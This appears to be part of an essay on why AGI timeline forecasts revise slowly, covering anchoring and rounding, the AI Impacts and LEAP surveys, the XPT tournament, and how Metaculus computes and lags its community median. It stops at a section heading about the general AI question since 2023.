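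Anchoring may also make a forecaster's whole distribution too narrow. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people asked for a range tend to start from their best estimate and not move far enough from it. In most of the studies they reviewed, about 30% of true values fell outside the limits that people had been 98% sure of. A forecaster whose best estimate is 2040 may therefore put their 10% date at 2035 when 2030 would better reflect their uncertainty. Their distribution then gives almost no probability to the next few years, so they have almost no reason to move their median when those years pass without AGI.

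### Professional forecasters

Economic forecasters appear to anchor on earlier figures, even though they know their subject and see their results every month. In *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and its Effect on Market Prices* (2007), Sean Campbell and Steven Sharpe tested whether average expert forecasts of monthly economic statistics from 1990 to 2006 were too close to the values published in the previous months. If forecasters had used those values properly, the values could not have helped to predict the forecasters' errors. Campbell and Sharpe found significant evidence of anchoring across a broad range of statistics.

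Campbell and Sharpe also found that bond yields reacted only to the part of the forecast error that anchoring did not explain. Traders seem to have known that the forecasts would be too close to recent values and corrected for it. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Birz, Dutta and Yu (2015) also found that past announcements predicted errors in forecasts of US economic statistics, and that the forecasts tended to be too low.

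This is evidence that experts anchor in their real work, but the economists anchored on the previous month's statistic, while the concern here is anchoring on one's own earlier forecast. The forecasts were also averages, which can lag for other reasons, so anchoring may not explain all of the bias. Bond traders could learn to correct for the bias because they saw new results every month, but readers of AGI forecasts have never seen an outcome and have no comparable way to learn how much to correct a date.

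### Round years

Rounding can make a forecast look sticky even when the forecaster's beliefs are changing. *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Manski and Molinari, 2010) found strong evidence of rounding in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans that asks how likely various future events are. The answers bunch at multiples of 10% and 5%. *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2022) found that each person's rounding habits were quite stable between 2002 and 2014. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near 0% and 100% than in the middle of the scale.

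Suppose a forecaster rounds their date for AGI to the nearest decade:

| Date of forecast | Date they believe | Date they publish |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2054 | 2050 |
| 2028 | 2046 | 2050 |
| 2030 | 2044 | 2040 |

Between 2026 and 2028 the forecaster's belief moves by eight years, but their published date stays the same. Their belief then moves by two years and the published date jumps by ten. A reader would see a stubborn forecaster who suddenly changed their mind, although the larger change in belief came before the published date moved.

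Rounding can also hide real stickiness. A forecaster whose expected date moves one year earlier every year, for no new reason, is updating too slowly, and the Nordhaus test would normally detect this. If that forecaster publishes only decades, the published date stays the same for nine years, jumps ten years earlier, and then stays the same for nine more, so no revision predicts the next.

Rounding to the nearest decade shifts a forecast by at most five years, so it can't fully explain why a forecaster still says 2050 when their other statements all imply 2035. To allow for rounding, an analyst can adapt the method of Giustinelli and colleagues, who replace each rounded answer with the range of beliefs that would have produced it. If a forecaster rounds to the nearest decade, "2050" becomes 2045 to 2055, and a move from "2050" to "2040" could reflect anything from almost no change in belief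 to a change of twenty years.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often AGI forecasts fall on 2030, 2040, 2045 or 2050. In the AI Futures Project's history, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts begin with 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, and by 2026 they include dates as precise as December 2030 and mid 2028. This is consistent with people rounding distant dates more coarsely than near ones. However, the 2070 date is the project's own conversion, so Kokotajlo may not have chosen that round number. Rounding explains unchanged forecasts better for the years when most dates were decades away than for today, when many forecasters give a month or a quarter.

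### Always twenty years away

People also round the number of years remaining, which can make an unchanged forecast seem to move later. Suppose a forecaster always believes that AGI will arrive in 2043 and gives the wait to the nearest ten years. In 2026, 2027 and 2028 they say "about twenty years", which a reader would take to mean 2046, 2047 and 2048. In 2029 the wait is fourteen years, so they say "about ten", and the implied date becomes 2039.

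*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) gives the best-known evidence that forecasters favour dates a particular number of years away. Its database contained 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the middle of any range. In 34 of the 95, that year was 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala called the bunching "weak evidence" that experts prefer this range. A common explanation is that twenty years is near enough to make a researcher's work important and far enough away that nobody will prove them wrong during their career.

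Researchers tested the Maes-Garreau law, a claim that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and rejected the law because only 12 of these fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The most quoted part of the paper is that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions. This was a mistake. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column of their spreadsheet, which recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority and not whether an expert had made it. Some people, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong then recounted an edited version of the data:

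| Group | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong still saw a preference for predicting AGI in 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", but warned that the data were very sparse. The preference is strongest among AGI researchers, which could be a selection effect. People who expect AGI in about twenty years have more reason to work on it, and to write about it, than people who expect it in a hundred. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* covers selection both in who becomes an expert and in who publishes, and estimates that the first biases predictions by decades. So in every period, published predictions may cluster at a similar number of years away because of who publishes, even if each person keeps to a fixed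 date.

The way predictions were collected also affects which dates appear in the database. AI Impacts (2015) found that several of its 70-year estimates came from a group that had apparently been asked whether AI would arrive within 70 years. In another case, Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The database counted Kurzweil's side as a prediction but not Kapor's, because "not by 2029" gives no arrival date.

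AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compared predictions from different periods in the same database to test whether forecasters keep placing AI the same number of years away. It found a correlation of only 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the predicted number of years until AI. If forecasters as a group had kept to the same dates, that number would have shrunk over time and the correlation would have been negative. Predictions from before and after 2000 also put AI a very similar number of years away. But most of the predictions were made within a decade or two of each other, so little could have changed between them.

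"Platt's law", a half-serious rule named after the writer Charles Platt, holds that forecasters put AGI thirty years away. The median in AI Impacts' analysis was thirty years, but the predictions were too widely scattered to show a habit of saying thirty. All six predictions from before 1980 gave less than thirty years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time if early predictions had followed the same pattern as later ones. The law also fails for the people who now publish dates most often. Kokotajlo's median, for example, was thirty years away in early 2020 but less than five years away by the end of 2022.

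If predictions from different people keep placing AGI about the same number of years away, that is very weak evidence that any of them was slow to update. Testing that would require the same people's answers at different times.

### What reduces the pull

Warning people about anchoring doesn't seem to help much. Epley and Gilovich reported that a warning led people to adjust further from their own starting points, but FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, a page in a catalogue of replications, lists two later attempts that did not confirm this. Kroworsch and colleagues (2021) found evidence against any effect of warnings. Röseler and colleagues (2024) again found strong anchoring, but its strength did not vary with warnings, mental distraction or how much people enjoy hard thinking. A forecaster who has read about anchoring may therefore still be prone to it.

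Thinking of reasons why the anchor might be wrong is a better-supported remedy. Researchers have reduced anchoring by prompting people to consider particular facts that count against the anchor. These prompts were specific to the question, so a general resolution to "consider the opposite" may not have the same benefit. A forecaster who earlier chose 2045 could make the exercise specific by supposing that AGI arrived in 2030 and explaining how, then supposing that it had not arrived by 2060 and explaining why. Nobody has tested this on AGI dates.

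Estimating the ends of the range separately from the middle also helps. According to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), Soll and Klayman (2004) found that people were less overconfident when they gave a lower and an upper limit separately than when they gave a single range. They suggested that each answer makes people search for different evidence. For AGI, this would mean settling the 10% and 90% dates, each from its own reasons, before thinking about the median.

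The way people enter their answers might also affect anchoring. In Röseler and colleagues' experiments, anchoring was strong when people typed a number but weak or absent when they marked a position on a visual scale or chose between two options. The two-option experiment had only 60 participants, so it is too early to conclude that changing the answer format would reduce anchoring.

The most obvious advice is to make a fresh estimate before looking at the old one. This is easy, but nobody seems to have run an experiment on whether it works for people revising their own long-range forecasts. It probably works best for people who have forgotten their old date, and people who publish dates for AGI rarely forget them. Tversky and Kahneman's students also anchored on numbers they had produced themselves, so a forecaster who hasn't looked at the old date can still anchor on a poor first guess.

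A forecaster can avoid starting from any date by building a model that produces one. Armstrong and Sotala recommend this because, in other fields, simple models built from experts' own criteria often predict better than the experts do. The AI Futures Project does this, and its published models let readers see which inputs changed between two forecasts. But someone still has to choose the inputs, and a forecaster who expects 2030 may accept inputs that give 2030 and look harder for mistakes in those that give 2040.

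## Repeated surveys of researchers and forecasters

Most AI researchers have never published a date for AGI, so surveys are the main record of what they expect. When the median date moves between rounds of a survey, respondents may have changed their minds, or different people may have responded. The surest way to tell is a *matched panel*, in which the same people answer the same question at two or more times, but the best-known surveys of AI researchers don't use one.

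### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, explains in AI Impacts' methods *FAQ* that the questions have stayed almost identical so that she can report changes over time. In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts wrote to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2022, 738 people answered, or 17% of those contacted. For 2023, it added three conferences and a journal, offered $50 for taking part, and got 2,778 answers, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) analyses the 2022 and 2023 answers and compares them with those from 2016.

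The main milestone is *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science. A smaller, randomly chosen group answered a question about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

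| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

To get each 50% date in this table, AI Impacts fitted a curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50%. This is not the same as the median of the respondents' own median dates, and it gives confident sceptics a lot of influence. If a tenth of respondents gave HLMI almost no chance this century, the rest would have to average 56% before the overall average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging depend on judgment calls.

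### Six years, one year of movement

Between 2016 and 2022, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2061 to 2060, though six years without HLMI should have pushed it later. The 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025, and so perhaps 6% by the summer of 2022. Ruling out arrival before then would have moved the median to the year in which the 2016 curve reached 53%, which is around 2064. The 2022 median was about four years earlier than that. This is a small response to six years of deep learning, though it is larger than the published medians suggest.

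Other answers moved later. The 10% date for HLMI became four years later and the 50% date for full automation 26 years later. Respondents have since given later dates to 15 of the 18 tasks on the 2016 list, which included folding laundry and writing a best-selling novel. Part of this shift may come from how AI Impacts collects the dates. It kept every task on the list whether or not AI could already do it, and people who answered in 2022 could not give a date before 2022, even for a task they thought AI had mastered in 2019.

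Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019 and also got a median of 2060, which seems to confirm that opinion stood still. However, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), much of their data is not directly comparable because they had reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI.

Most respondents to the 2022 survey had not answered the 2016 one, so few of them can have been anchored on their own earlier answer. They could have been anchored on the published forecasts, because the 2022 invitation linked to the Google Scholar page for the 2016 survey, whose abstract is about when AI will reach various milestones. Probably few followed the link before answering, so this is at most a small part of why forecasts are slow to change.

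### One year, thirteen years of movement

The 2022 survey closed on August 3, about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the next survey, which opened in October 2023, the median forecast date was 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for full automation. Between the two surveys, researchers had seen a year of rapid progress, two widely signed open letters about the dangers of AI, and the first serious attempts by governments to regulate it.

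AI Impacts had also changed whom it asked, which could have produced the drop without anyone changing their mind. Grace and colleagues checked this by splitting the 2023 respondents into those who had published at the two original conferences and everyone else. The two groups' HLMI dates were within about three months of each other, so adding new venues explains almost none of the drop in that date. Their dates for full automation differed by about six years, which is still small next to the 48-year drop.

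A change in the mix of nationalities could account for at most about four of the 13 years. In 2023, people who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, and they were about 39% of those whose region is known. The four-year figure assumes that nobody from that group answered in 2022, but the 2022 survey did include such people, and they expected HLMI earlier then too. A change in seniority is no better an explanation, because neither years in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on people's HLMI dates.

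Most of the shift was therefore a real change of opinion in the field. Without surveys that question the same people each time, nobody can tell whether most researchers moved their dates by a decade or a minority moved theirs by much more.

The change was also uneven. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% date moved earlier by only one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. For the occupation of AI researcher, it moved earlier by about 22 years among respondents who were asked to name a year. So researchers' views about the next few years had changed only slightly by 2023, but they expected the later steps to follow much sooner. They may have come to believe that AI would speed up AI research, or they may hold their views about distant dates less firmly and so change them more easily.

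There is some evidence that the field's shift to earlier dates in 2023 was a late correction rather than an overreaction. AI Impacts asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area had covered since they joined it. Assuming progress continued at the same rate, their answers implied a median wait of 19 years, compared with 24 when they estimated a date for HLMI directly and 93 for full automation. Even 19 years is probably too long, because 60% said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. However, human-level ability in many separate areas would not necessarily amount to HLMI.

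Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. The rest may have worked out an answer on the spot, and that month's news could have strongly influenced it. Forecasts made this way can stay the same for years and then jump, even if nobody was stubbornly holding on to a date.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024, with more than a thousand researchers. According to Todd, the median respondent expected AI to solve a long-standing open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. The 2023 shift toward earlier dates was evidently too small, at least for mathematics.

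### Asking for a year and asking for a probability

The wording of the question affects these dates more than any year's news has. AI Impacts asks a random half of its respondents how many years it will be until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and asks the other half how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with settled beliefs would give answers that fit the same curve either way. In 2023 the first group's answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, and the second group's by 2057. The published median of 2047 combines the two. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had a gap in the same direction.

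Since respondents did not choose their version, the gap must come from the questions. Each version supplies some numbers, which may anchor people's answers. Respondents asked for the year when the chance reaches 50% must accept that there is such a year, and may look for one within a normal career. When asked for the probability "within 20 years", they may find it rash to give more than 30% to something so extraordinary. Someone who answers 10%, 30% and 45% for the three periods may not realise that their median is more than forty years away.

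The 17-year gap between the two versions of the question does not undermine the 13-year shift, because AI Impacts combined the versions in the same way in 2022 and 2023. Even the later of the two 2023 dates was 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the combined date in 2022. But if two organisations ask the question in different ways, comparing their surveys can produce or hide a shift that large.

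The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labor is larger still. In every edition, full automation was forecast to come more than sixty years after HLMI, although machines that can do every task better than people should also be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why. They point out that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted, and that people who dated full automation had first considered several occupations, including one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Considering such a hard case first probably makes full automation seem further away.

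### LEAP, a matched panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The first survey, in the summer of 2025, included a question about how much AI will affect society by 2040, and the eighth, between April 20 and May 11, 2026, repeated it. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both surveys.

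Panelists used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 covers events on the scale of the rise of humans. Each panelist assigned probabilities to the levels, and the institute used them to calculate an average level.

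| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to every expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level, which is a moderate revision for nine months. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" as the most likely level also rose, from 38% to 53%, and that level replaced "technology of the decade" as the superforecasters' most common choice.

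The institute also reports that 74% of these panelists stayed within one point of their first forecast. This group may include people who changed their minds considerably, because one point is the distance from credit cards to electricity. A panelist who went from 7.2 to 8.1, for example, would be included. Of the others, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. Individual forecasts therefore moved much more than the averages did, and their movements largely cancelled out, as they often do in economic forecasts.

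Some of the movement in both directions is probably noise, because few people can reproduce a probability distribution over ten levels nine months later. The institute does not report whether panelists could see their first answers when they gave their second. If they could, anchoring might partly explain the small average change. If they couldn't, the small change would be better evidence that their opinions had hardly moved. The question is about AI's effect on society, which depends on laws, investment and habits as well as on what AI can do, so a panelist could have become much more impressed by AI and still barely changed their forecast for 2040.

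### LEAP's date for AGI

The same survey asked the panel for a date for AGI for the first time, so there is no revision to measure yet. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. Panelists estimated the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and then the year in which they expected this, assuming it happened at all.

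The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, their median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

LEAP's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the experts give an 80% chance. The overall probability therefore reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional probabilities for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%), so the experts' unconditional median is roughly 2057. This is approximate because the 80% and the dates are separate medians and may come from different people. Comparing LEAP's 2050 with an unconditional forecast makes the panel's median look about seven years earlier than it is.

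Later waves have covered other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the tenth, in which the institute asked about deaths from disease, economic growth and life satisfaction if AI progresses slowly or rapidly.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months discussing catastrophic risks in teams and refining their forecasts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. These medians came from small samples of at most 34 superforecasters and 24 experts, only nine of whom specialised in AI. Forecasting closed on October 31, a month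 before ChatGPT's release.

Superforecasters gave a date of 2060 in the tournament and 2047 in LEAP, less than four years later. These figures can show that superforecasters now expect powerful AI sooner, but not by how much, because the two questions differed. The tournament's milestone was much easier than LEAP's. It defined "advanced AI" as a single system that could reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with a hostile questioner, answer questions well in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from 100 hours of play or less. A system might do all this and still be worse than a good lawyer at most of a lawyer's work. Giving an earlier date to a harder milestone suggests that the real change was more than 13 years. However, LEAP's 2047 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the tournament's 2060 has no such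 condition, which suggests that the change was smaller.

Question wording also affected the answers superforecasters gave in a survey soon after the tournament ended. They gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, this time defined as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or would transform the world as much. About 26% of them gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance, but about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within the next fifty years, which is almost the same claim. Since the same people can answer so differently within one questionnaire, a difference of a few years between two surveys is little evidence that anybody changed their mind.

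### Forecasts that have come due

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, the most important limitation of expert surveys is that experts have no track record on AGI itself. They do have one on the steps towards it. Todd, who is a LEAP panelist, compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened by October 2026:

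| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
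| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

Todd expected higher scores than most panelists did on both benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14% for LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026. Assuming that whatever AI company leaders promised within six months would take six to eighteen months would have been about right. Forecasters were too slow on some questions, but most correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

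LEAP's forecast of METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate is the most informative about how people revise. The time horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The median expert predicted that it would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The time horizon had risen 1.6 hours in less than three weeks, while the median expert had forecast a rise of 1.9 hours over eight months. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, and in October he judged that this was on track.

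Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months means doubling about every seven months, almost exactly METR's long-run average for the 50% horizon. By April, however, the AI Futures Project was estimating a doubling time of four months, which would bring the horizon to about 6.4 hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's figure. The typical panelist seems to have accepted how capable AI is now, but not how fast it is improving.

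Forecasters who keep favoring the slower long-run trend will be too slow again and again, even if they fully correct their starting point after every miss. Whether that is stickiness depends on why they favor it. A fast spell may be luck, so giving weight to the long-run average is good practice. Todd explains his own misses this way. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts ended up halfway between the two. He also underestimated how quickly benchmark scores rise once a model begins to solve some of the problems. These were flaws in his model that he had corrected by the end of 2025, and his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

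Most LEAP panelists had seen the same results by April 2026 and still forecast progress at the old pace or slower. The median expert's date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, but a horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would reach eight hours in autumn 2027 even if it doubled only every seven months, as it had before. These experts must have either expected progress to slow sharply or picked 2030 because it is a familiar year. Superforecasters said 2028, much closer to the trend, and the public said 2037.

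Many misses in the same direction are weaker evidence of slow updating than they seem, because they can share one cause. Scores in mathematics and programming, time horizons and revenue all depend on how fast AI is improving, so a forecaster who underestimated that pace in the summer of 2025 would have predicted too little progress on every question that came due. The forecaster's later predictions are better evidence. If the panel's median for time horizons still implies a doubling every seven months after another year of faster growth, it will be hard to defend that forecast as caution.

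## How a forecasting platform's median is computed and why it can lag

Researchers who answer an AI Impacts survey may not be surveyed again for a year or more. Metaculus lets forecasters change their predicted dates at any time, so its published median could follow the news almost daily. How closely it does so depends on how many forecasters return to update their predictions and how Metaculus weights those predictions.

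Two Metaculus questions give the longest public record of AGI forecasts. *When will the first general AI system be devised* has about 1,900 forecasters and a demanding milestone, which includes robotics and a two-hour adversarial Turing test. The older "weakly general AI" question has an easier milestone.

### From one forecast to the published date

On a date question, a forecaster enters a whole probability distribution by moving sliders under a graph. Metaculus then takes four steps:

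1. It keeps only the latest forecast from each person.
2. It lines these up from oldest to newest and numbers them from 1 to N.
3. It gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n.
4. It combines the weighted distributions into one and publishes the date at which the total reaches 50%.

Metaculus designed this rule to respond to big changes in opinion while staying fairly insensitive to outliers. With N forecasters, Metaculus estimates that about √N people must enter or update a forecast to change the median substantially, which is about 44 people when N is 1,900.

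Under this formula, the newest of 1,900 forecasts has about 1.2% of the total weight, about 22 times its share under equal weighting. The newest 44 together have about 40%, and the newest 59 have half. The 950th forecast, halfway through the list, has about 1/350,000 of the newest one's weight. People who entered a date years ago and never updated it therefore have almost no influence, as long as enough others have forecast since.

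A forecast's weight depends on its place in the queue, not its age. If nobody submits a forecast for six months, the weights stay the same and the median reflects what people thought half a year ago. The formula also doesn't account for skill, so a newcomer's first forecast counts as much as an equally recent one from the site's best forecaster. Until November 2024, Metaculus calculated a second figure that took track records into account.

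### A median can lag when nobody is sticky

Suppose all 1,900 forecasters give AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the start of 2030, 40% by 2032 and 50% by 2034. News then justifies raising these figures to 50%, 65% and 75%. Some forecasters return to the site and adopt the new figures in full, and the rest don't return.

| Forecasters who have returned | Their share of the weight | Published median |
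|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Start of 2034 |
| 44 | 40% | Start of 2032 |
| 100 | 70% | Start of 2031 |
| 200 | 91% | Spring 2030 |
| 1,900 | 100% | Start of 2030 |

The median moves by two years, then one year, then nine months, always in the same direction. The Nordhaus test would detect slow revision here, even though everyone who revised made their full change in one step. Dovern and colleagues found little staggered updating among professional economic forecasters, but volunteers have much less reason to update regularly on a question that may stay open for decades.

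How long the lag lasts depends on how quickly people add or update forecasts. The general AI question had 1,437 forecasters in December 2024 and about 1,800 by late October 2025, a gain of about 35 a month. At that rate, newcomers alone could have replaced half the weight in the median in about seven weeks. Over the following year the question gained at most about 200 forecasters, and at that slower rate the same replacement would take more than three months. Returning forecasters also refresh the median, but the published count doesn't show how many return.

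Old forecasts tend to make the median too late when AI progress speeds up, but they can also make it too early when little happens. As years pass without AGI, the median should move later, but a forecast last updated in 2024 still has probability on 2025.

To reduce stale forecasts, Metaculus now lets forecasters withdraw a forecast they don't want to keep updating. It also withdraws forecasts automatically, by default after 10% of the question's lifetime, unless the forecaster updates or confirms them. On a six-month question, that is 18 days. But *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) opened in January 2020 and was set to close on January 1, 2200. Ten percent of that is 18 years, so at the default setting a forecast from 2020 would lapse in 2038. The general AI question accepts dates up to the end of 2199, so its lifetime is probably about as long.

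A withdrawn forecast can move the median even when nobody has changed their mind. In an example from Metaculus, three people give probabilities of 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the median drops to 50%.

Instead of withdrawing a forecast, a forecaster can "reaffirm" it by entering it again. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* encourages this because a reaffirmed forecast gets the weight of a new one, which should make the aggregate more accurate. But it also lets the median jump when nobody has changed their mind. If 44 people who have believed in 2028 for a year all reaffirm in the week of a big model release, the median could fall by a year or more. Even when people have changed their minds, the jump comes when they return to the site, which may be months after they were persuaded.

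### Copying the crowd

Forecasters usually see the community's median before they enter their own date, which may pull their forecasts towards it. Metaculus hides the median when a question first opens so that the earliest forecasts don't bias later ones, and users can hide it permanently in their settings. The initial hiding period no longer helps with the AGI questions, because their medians have been visible for years.

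There is little direct evidence of how strongly the displayed median influences forecasters. Some regular users have complained that people crowd toward it, and one forecaster on the question about weakly general AI reported deferring somewhat to the community. Laboratory experiments on anchoring make an effect likely, but there appears to be no published experiment in which some AGI forecasters saw the median and others did not.

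Copying the community's forecast can be reasonable for an individual. The community's forecast is often better than any one person's, and someone who copies it on every question gets a good "baseline" score, one of Metaculus's two main measures. But a copied forecast counts as if it were a new opinion, which slows changes in the median. In the example above, 44 returning forecasters moved the median by two years. If every second one had copied the old figure, the median would have moved by only one year, to the start of 2033.

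### The steep fall of 2022

The weakly general question fell fastest in the spring and early summer of 2022:

| Date | Median for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 |
| August 2020 | 2032 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| April 12, 2022 | 2036 |
| April 19, 2022, 2 p.m. | November 2032 |
| April 19, 2022, 4:42 p.m. | June 14, 2032 |
| April 21, 2022 | January 30, 2032 |
| June 19, 2022 | January 9, 2029 |
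| July 3, 2022 | March 21, 2029 |
| December 9, 2022 | October 30, 2027 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 |

The first and last readings come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Those from April 19 to December come from a blogger's log in *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022), and the rest come from a forum discussion.

That discussion began when Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, called the drop to 2036 a massive update and attributed it to recent papers. Commenters were less sure, and one asked whether existing forecasters had changed their minds or new ones with earlier dates had joined, noting that the number of forecasters had grown from 284 to 354 in a month. Under the weighting formula, those 70 newcomers would have held about 87% of the weight if nobody else had updated. Existing forecasters were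 updating too, so the newcomers' actual share was lower, but they could still have caused much of the fall by themselves.

Another commenter pointed out that the median had been 2032 in August 2020. It rose fifteen years by October 2021, far too much to be the effect of fourteen months passing without AGI. So the first part of the 2022 fall, from 2047 back to 2032, reversed that rise. The median didn't go clearly below its 2020 level until after late April. It also moved five months in under three hours on April 19, which shows how few people were needed to move it. With about 350 forecasters, one new forecast had nearly 3% of the weight.

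Part of the later fall was a response to evidence. In May 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a single system that could both handle language and play Atari games. The question requires such a combination, and one forecaster who had doubted that anybody would bother to build it moved their forecast from 2034 to 2026 when DeepMind did.

Metaculus users also tried to predict what date the best forecasters would give that summer, in *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020). When that question closed on April 26, its median was May 2035, with a 25% chance of a date before May 2031. The answer turned out to be June 2030. The median was probably stale as well as wrong, because the main question was already at early 2032. The side question had only 81 forecasters, so about nine would have been enough to bring its median up to date.

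People have also disagreed about when the median on the general AI question began to fall. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) prompted a reader to plot the question's history. A straight line through the whole record fell by 5.5 years per year and implied AGI in October 2025. The AI writer Gwern saw an inverted V, in which the median drifted later through 2021 and then turned around that December. This puzzled him because the obvious causes, such as the language models Chinchilla and PaLM, came in the spring of 2022. A line fitted only to the data from 2022 onwards fell by 16 years per year and implied AGI by October 31, 2023. A third commenter thought the record was too noisy to date the turn to a particular month, and saw one steep drop in early 2022 followed by a nearly flat stretch.

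Both extrapolated dates have passed without AGI. The flat stretch came later than the third commenter thought. According to The Decoder, the median was still around mid-2057 in the spring of 2022, about 2040 at the end of October, and October 2031 the next spring. The rise may well have stopped in December 2021, but most of the fall came after the papers Gwern had in mind. The median fell by about 26 years in total, about 17 of them before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022.

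### The general AI question since 2023

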